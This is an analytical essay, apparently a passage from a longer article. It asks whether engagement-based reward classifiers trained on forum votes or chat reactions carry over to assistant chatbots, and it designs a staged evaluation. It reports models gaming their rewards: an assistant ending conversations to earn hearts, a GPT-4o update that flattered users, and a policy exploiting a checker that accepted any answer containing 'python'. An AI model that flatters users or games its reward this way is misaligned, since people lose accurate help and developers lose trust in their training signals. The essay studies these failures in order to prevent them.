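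The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The assistant learned to end conversations early, sometimes answering a greeting with a farewell, and asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. Chai's continuation label would have penalized the same goodbyes, so even inside chat products, two engagement signals can push a model in opposite directions.

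Replies didn't get longer, so length can't explain the extra hearts. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warmer tone may be part of a better reply. But Han and colleagues found that the classifier did poorly at separating factual replies from non-factual ones, and they judged it useful mainly for tone and style.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

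On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they "may have played a part" in the sycophancy. The company believed the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had likely amplified the shift.

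OpenAI's account gives no results for a version trained without the thumbs reward, so it doesn't show that thumbs-up data caused the problem or how much the data contributed.

According to OpenAI's account, its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings among other measures, so the test partly measured the same preference that training had rewarded. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

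Approval and quality can also diverge in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to look for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs or replace the user's judgement. In one pattern, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, which users apparently sent unchanged. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted.

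In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those the system flagged as moderate or severe had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. The flagged behaviour is concentrated in personal topics such as relationships, where users may give more thumbs-ups anyway, so the comparison doesn't prove that the behaviour caused the higher rate. A preference model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless also sometimes favoured such replies, so replacing user ratings with an ordinary preference model wouldn't reliably fix the problem.

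Users' messages contain more detail than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they are also noisy. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines feedback in users' follow-up messages in two public chat datasets, LMSYS and WildChat. A complaint can show what the user wanted, but attempts to improve a model with this information had mixed results.

### Why Meta's character team kept paying annotators

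*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's goal was engagement, and they had data from millions of users, but their main reward came from annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies.

Nie and colleagues trained classifiers on user reactions. In a small study, the classifiers that predicted thumbs-ups and whether users would continue within ten minutes gave similar results to the annotator-trained reward model when comparing model versions. Nie and colleagues still found them unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so the classifier learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. Someone who asks why their tomato seedlings are falling over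 might therefore get a confident guess when it would be better to ask about the stem. Users also gave thumbs-ups at the end of conversations, where thanks and good-night wishes are common.

The classifiers had shortcuts similar to those on Reddit. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier could score the type of conversation instead of the reply. It could also rely on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier. Comparing replies to the same message should remove much of both effects, just as it removes the effect of a community's pass rate on Reddit. It would not remove the preference for goodbyes.

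Nie and colleagues eventually used the reaction classifiers only as additional scores when selecting replies to train on. Seven of the eight versions they released after launch increased engagement in week-long tests. One of those seven raised a measure of how much active users engaged by 19.4%.

The exception, version 12, shows that annotators' choices don't prevent over-optimisation. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. Yet engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team then capped this win rate at 65%.

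Their reward models also quickly became less accurate on newer data. A model trained on annotations up to September 2024 had the following pairwise accuracy on that month's batch and later ones.

| Annotators' role | September | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a finished conversation | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| Chatted with the character themselves | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |

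The annotation guidelines stayed nearly the same, but the product kept changing. Within a month, the model was no better than chance at predicting the choices of people in the conversation. Disagreement between annotators may explain some of the low accuracy. In a separate experiment, reward models matched a single annotator's choice about 60% of the time, but about 71% to 73% when three annotators agreed.

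### What this means for a forum-trained score

These results make it unlikely that the interface is the only obstacle. KARMA's chat formatting only imitates a private conversation, but the heart classifier was trained on real ones, and an assistant trained with it still said goodbye too often. None of these studies tested a forum-trained score on the same replies, so they can't show how much worse Reddit votes would have done.

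Forum votes may even be less biased toward flattery than feedback from chat users, because spectators have less reason to upvote a compliment to somebody else. But spectators do reward agreement with their own group, as the Guardian comments suggest, so a score trained on forum votes may favor replies that flatter the group instead of the user.

Pang's results also suggest that developers could label forum comments by how the original poster replied. A comment that received "Thanks, that fixed it" would count as a success whatever its vote total. This would leave far fewer labelled comments, because many askers never return, and it could bring back the preference for pleasing replies. But the labels would be closer to the judgement of the person who needed the answer.

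The effect of an engagement score also depends on how the developer uses it. Chai's and Pang's systems only chose among replies that the chatbot had already written, and Nie's team gave user reactions a minor role in selecting training examples. Scott and Roberts made predicted karma the only reward for KARMA's policies, apart from the KL penalty. Han's assistant had separate rewards for helpfulness and safety and still drifted towards saying goodbye, so a policy trained on karma alone has even less to stop it from learning whatever habits earn votes.

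## A test that could show transfer or its failure

When a developer trains a chat model on karma, the audience, the interface and the author of the replies all change at once. A more informative test would keep the classifier fixed, change one of these at a time and measure accuracy after each change. None of the studies described so far did this for a forum-trained score.

Each step of the test measures the classifier's pairwise accuracy on replies to the same message. The test starts with votes in new threads from communities in the classifier's training data.

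### Four steps from the forum to the chat

Researchers first test the classifier on votes from communities it has never seen. A drop in performance would mean it had learned the habits of particular communities. KARMA's dataset suits this step because it covers 14,000 communities, while ComPRed's 187 subreddits are easier to split by subject. The base language model's pre-training data may include the test threads, so newer threads would be safer.

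Next, people judge replies from the same threads. This changes both who is judging and how the conversation looks, so the researchers should split the raters into two groups. One group sees a forum thread without vote counts. The other sees the post as a user's message in a private chat and the comment as the assistant's answer. Both groups answer the same question, such as "If you had written this message, which reply would you rather get?"

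In the invented thread about falling tomato seedlings, the joke got 80 points and the rot diagnosis got 36. If both groups of raters prefer the diagnosis, the problem is the label, because votes were a poor guide to what an asker wants. If only the chat group prefers it, the difference between the groups comes from the private setting.

KARMA's classifier also uses rival replies as input, and a private chat has none. The researchers should first measure how much accuracy on votes falls when they leave those replies out. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of the missing input for a failure to transfer.

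Stanford's SHP dataset could supply the pairs for this step, but the researchers would have to collect such ratings themselves, because the dataset contains only votes. It also includes only pairs in which the later comment got more votes.

In the step from human to machine authors, assistants answer the same posts and the raters judge those answers in the chat layout. Both replies in a pair should come from a machine, because the classifier could otherwise gain accuracy by recognising human writing. A drop in accuracy at this step would suggest that the cause is faults rarely found in people's comments, such as a fluent sentence that reverses its own meaning.

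UPHELD, a dataset of 30,715 rated conversation continuations, is a partial substitute. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional script writers to write conversations on subjects such as travel planning and tutoring. Models including GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 then wrote alternatives to the human turns, and five people rated each one. Some continuations are random, so it is easy to check whether a classifier can reject an irrelevant reply, which DialogRPT's engagement models could barely do on Reddit.

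The UPHELD raters scored how closely each continuation matched the human turn in content and style, but they judged its quality only as reasonable or unreasonable. Subasic and colleagues chose these two options because people in a pilot study struggled to rank reasonable replies. The ratings can therefore show whether a classifier avoids bad replies, but not whether it finds the better of two good ones. The raters also saw the human turn next to the machine's, which may have influenced them. The conversations are scripts, so nobody in them needed an answer.

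The last step uses real conversations with an assistant, which differ from Reddit posts in subject, length and who judges them. Outside raters should therefore judge the same pairs as the users. If the reward model does worse on outside ratings of real chats than on machine answers to Reddit posts, the drop would come from the kind of conversation. A gap between outside raters and users on the same pairs would come from whether the judge took part in the conversation.

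*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) gives some reason to expect such a gap. It compared the emotions people reported in their own posts with those others read into them. Agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) ranged from 0 to 0.45. An outsider who misreads how someone feels could easily misjudge which answer they want, though labeling emotions is a different task from rating replies.

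Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, tested this more directly. They used 6,474 assistant turns from Chinese conversations about planning tasks, which the users themselves had rated from 1 to 5. General-purpose language model judges had rank correlations of only 0.11 to 0.16 with these ratings, while a judge that also used the person's earlier ratings reached 0.37. But a baseline that took its score from the same user's history reached 0.35, so much of the improvement may come from knowing how generous each user is, which wouldn't help anyone choose between two replies for the same user.

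### Public data for the last step

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful public set of users' own choices. It contains 16,038 Chatbot Arena comparisons by 6,120 people, and 8,842 of the comparisons are in English. However, the 20 models compared are now old, and people who visit a site to compare chatbots may want different things from someone who needs help with a tax return.

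*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides judgements from outside raters. It contains 40,476 comparisons of replies to prompts that people had sent to chatbots, and three to five annotators judged each pair. In longer conversations, the researchers replaced the assistant's earlier turns with new ones from other models, so a user's follow-up may respond to something no longer there. They also kept only the three judgements that agreed best for each pair and discarded pairs that still showed large disagreement. This makes the labels cleaner for training but hides how often ordinary raters disagree.

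Two smaller datasets could serve as extra checks. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) uses 107 English dialogues in which ChatGPT users marked the replies that dissatisfied them. In *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025), five language-technology researchers rated 600 dialogues between students and chatbots, but they rated each dialogue as a whole, so the ratings don't show which replies were poor.

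None of these sets has judgements from both the user and outside raters. The cheapest way to get both would be to show existing Chatbot Arena pairs to new raters. For example, five judgements on each of 1,500 pairs, at two minutes per judgement and $12 an hour, would cost $3,000 before fees.

### What the classifier has to beat

Reply length is the simplest baseline, but longer replies aren't always better. On tests of correctness, Frick and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.46 for a "naive verbosity" model, and only 0.31 on programming problems. If that model picks longer answers, as its name suggests, picking the shorter ones would do well on programming. Researchers should use separate data to decide whether the baseline picks longer or shorter replies.

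Formatting can also reveal which reply is preferred. In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), nine surface features, including length, lists and bold text, predicted the preferred reply on one benchmark with a score of 0.980. A classifier could therefore do very well there without judging the content. The test should include many pairs in which the two replies have similar length and format.

Perplexity should come from the same base model as the classifier. Durmus and colleagues recommend comparing every new dialogue metric with simple measures like these. Their results also support including a measure that combines length and perplexity, with weights fitted on data other than the target data.

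A reward model trained on assistant preferences would show what accuracy is possible. Researchers could train one on HelpSteer3-Preference, using the same base model and number of examples as the forum classifier. If it also fails to predict users' choices, the base model may be too small or the choices too noisy for researchers to learn much about forum votes from the test.

The last baseline is the same classifier trained on the same replies with shuffled labels. It should be right on half of the pairs on average, and repeating the shuffle several times would show how far its accuracy can differ from 0.5 by chance.

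With KARMA's type of label, a useful variation is to shuffle the labels only among replies in the same thread. A classifier trained this way can't learn which reply in a thread did better, but it can still learn which threads have many rewarding replies. If long replies are common in those threads, it may learn to prefer long replies everywhere. Any accuracy above 0.5 would show how much such differences between threads can raise a classifier's accuracy.

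### The share of skill retained

A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret if the baselines also change, so the comparison should use the classifier's lead over the best of them. The share of skill retained is

(accuracy in the target − best baseline in the target) / (accuracy in the source − best baseline in the source)

A value of 1 means the classifier kept its whole lead, 0 means a simple baseline does just as well, and a negative value means the baseline does better. The reward model trained on assistant preferences doesn't count as a baseline here.

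On Reddit upvotes, Gao and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.683 for DialogRPT and 0.571 for the best baseline. As an illustration, suppose that DialogRPT matches 0.58 of users' choices in a chat assistant and the best baseline there matches 0.57. The share retained is

(0.58 − 0.57) / (0.683 − 0.571) = 0.01 / 0.112 ≈ 0.09

so the classifier has lost about 91% of its lead. If the researchers had compared both results with chance instead, they would have got 0.08 / 0.183, or about 0.44, and could have reported that almost half of the skill carried over.

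The ratio is unstable when the classifier's lead in the source is small, and meaningless when there is no lead. Researchers should always report both leads alongside the ratio.

### How many comparisons?

Telling an accuracy of 0.55 from chance takes more data than many of the older chatbot tests had. For an 80% probability of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of independent pairs is

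(1.96 × √0.25 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780

Pairs from the same conversation aren't independent, because the same feature of the conversation may cause a classifier to get all of them wrong. If ten pairs come from each conversation and their results correlate at 0.1, the researchers need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many pairs as they would if the pairs were independent, or about 1,480 pairs from 148 conversations. A pilot study should check the assumed correlation of 0.1.

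Showing that the classifier beats a baseline takes more pairs than showing that it beats chance. Only the pairs where one of the two is right and the other is wrong help to separate them. If d is the share of such pairs, the required number is roughly

7.85 × d / lead²

If d is 0.4 (again an illustration), detecting a lead of 0.05 takes about 1,250 independent pairs, and detecting a lead of 0.01 takes about 31,400. DialogRPT's crowd test had 1,000 pairs. In a test of that size, the invented lead of 0.01 would have a margin of error of about 0.04, and the share of skill retained, estimated at 0.09, could be anywhere from −0.26 to 0.44. That range would include both complete failure and partial success.

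### The most that any model could score

Even a perfect judge of replies wouldn't reach 100%, because raters make mistakes and disagree. If two raters agree on 70% of pairs, and each independently picks the worse reply at the same rate e, then

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.70

which gives e ≈ 0.18. A perfect model would therefore match one rater about 82% of the time. It would match the majority of five such raters about 95% of the time, because their mistakes would often cancel out.

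Agreement can easily be lower than 70%. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators read two dialogues and chose the system that the user would find more satisfying. When neither called it a tie, two annotators agreed 65.1% of the time, which puts the ceiling at about 77% under the same assumptions. Two language model judges matched the annotators' untied choices 76.3% of the time on average, which is close to that ceiling.

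The question that raters answer also matters. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two annotators judged whether chatbot conversations had completed the user's task, and agreed on only 62% of labels. They disagreed mostly about conversations without a concrete task, such as one where the user just says "Hi". Researchers could run a pilot study to find and remove such conversations before the main test.

Noise also shrinks the classifier's measured lead. If the raters' mistakes are independent of the classifier's and the baseline's, the lead is multiplied by 1 − 2e. A true lead of 0.10 would be measured as 0.063 with one rater and 0.091 with the majority of five. If the researchers compared a panel of five outsiders with a single user, the lead would look almost a third smaller with the user, even if the user and the outsiders wanted the same thing. They should compare the user with one outsider chosen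 at random.

These calculations treat disagreement as error, but two users can want different replies for good reasons. Raters can also share a bias. If they all favour confident answers, a perfect judge of quality would match them less than 82% of the time, while a classifier with the same bias could match them more often.

### Training on the real and the shuffled reward

High accuracy in all four steps would justify using the score to choose between existing replies, but not necessarily training a model on it. Frick and colleagues tuned one base model with several different reward models and had people on Chatbot Arena compare the resulting models. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse chat models.

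Their data also allows a test that takes little compute and can be run before any training. The data contains 32 responses from the same model to each of 2,555 prompts with checkable answers. Researchers could have the forum classifier choose the best of two responses, then of four, and so on up to 32. If the share of correct choices starts to fall as the number of responses grows, the classifier is choosing wrong responses that it mistakenly scores highly, and training would probably make this worse.

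The test trains two copies of a chat model, one with rewards from the classifier trained on real votes and the other with rewards from the classifier trained on shuffled labels. KARMA had no shuffled-label control, so its effects could have come from PPO rather than from karma.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how misleading results could be without a control. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, they used random rewards to train a version of OLMo 2, an open language model, on prompts that told it to solve a maths problem but contained random tokens instead of one. Its accuracy on real arithmetic problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), models also coped best with random rewards on tasks that already suited them. The control must therefore use the same starting model and prompts as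 the real run.

Unlike a coin flip, a classifier trained on shuffled labels gives the same reply the same score every time. *Checking the Checkers* distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which a policy can learn to trigger. In one experiment the review describes, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A policy might likewise learn to use a word that the shuffled classifier happens to score highly. The shuffled classifier is a good control because the real one may also favor some features by accident.

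The two rewards need the same scale. A classifier trained on shuffled labels learns nothing from them and gives nearly every reply the same probability, so the KL penalty would keep its policy close to the starting model. The control would then look harmless only because its policy had barely changed. Researchers can avoid this by rescaling the shuffled-label scores to vary as much as the real ones on the starting model's replies, and by comparing policies that have moved equally far from that model.

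People then compare replies from the two trained policies and the starting model without knowing which model wrote each reply. The comparison has to include the starting model because random rewards on a broad range of prompts can damage a model, as *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* found. A karma-trained policy could beat a damaged control and still be worse than the model it started from.

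Each arm also needs several training runs. In another experiment by Mao and colleagues, the best of 16 runs raised accuracy from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 percentage points. More raters can't make up for too few runs. For example, if 780 comparisons are spread over five runs and results from the same run correlate at just 0.02, they provide about as much information as 190 independent comparisons.

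People who compare replies may miss a false claim that is stated confidently, so other people should check the factual claims against sources, also without knowing which model wrote them. For example, suppose 10% of replies from one policy and 15% from the other contain a false claim. The researchers would need about 690 checked replies per policy to detect that difference with 80% power. These checks would test Scott and Roberts's conclusion that the loss of factuality comes from the reward. If the policy trained on the shuffled reward became just as inaccurate as the one trained on the unshuffled reward, PPO would be the more likely cause.

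### Reading the results

In the table, "lead" means the classifier's advantage over the best simple baseline.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The lead shrinks in unseen communities | The classifier learned local habits |
| The lead shrinks when people judge the same replies in the forum layout | Votes are a poor measure of what the raters want, even on Reddit |
| The lead shrinks only in the chat layout | The private setting changes which reply is better |
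| The lead shrinks when machines write the replies | The classifier misses faults that are rare in human comments |
| The lead holds with outside raters but shrinks with users | The score reflects what observers like more than what the user wants |
| No score beats the baselines on users' choices, including the reward model trained on assistant preferences | The test is too noisy, or the base model too weak, to decide |
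| The lead holds at every step, but the karma-trained policy loses to the starting model | The score can rank ordinary replies, but training exploits its mistakes |
| The real and shuffled rewards improve the chat model equally | The improvement comes from the training procedure, not from karma |
| The karma-trained policy wins comparisons but makes more false claims than both other models | Karma improves appeal at the cost of accuracy |
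| The lead holds at every step, and the karma-trained policy beats both other models without losing accuracy | The score transfers to this kind of assistant and these users |

Real results would probably show small losses at several steps. The researchers should then calculate a margin of error for each loss before blaming any one change. The comparison between the forum and chat layouts would be the most precise for its sample size, because both groups of raters judge the same replies.

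A developer who only wants to know whether a forum classifier is useful could skip the earlier steps and start with the Chatbot Arena votes, which are public and take little computing time to score. The Reddit-trained model in *WorldPM* agreed with 55.1% of such votes. That is low, but it should be compared with the accuracy of a length rule on the same pairs. If a classifier clearly beats the baselines on these votes, the developer can move on to the training runs. If it doesn't, the earlier steps can show whether to change the label, the source of the votes or the replies in the training data.
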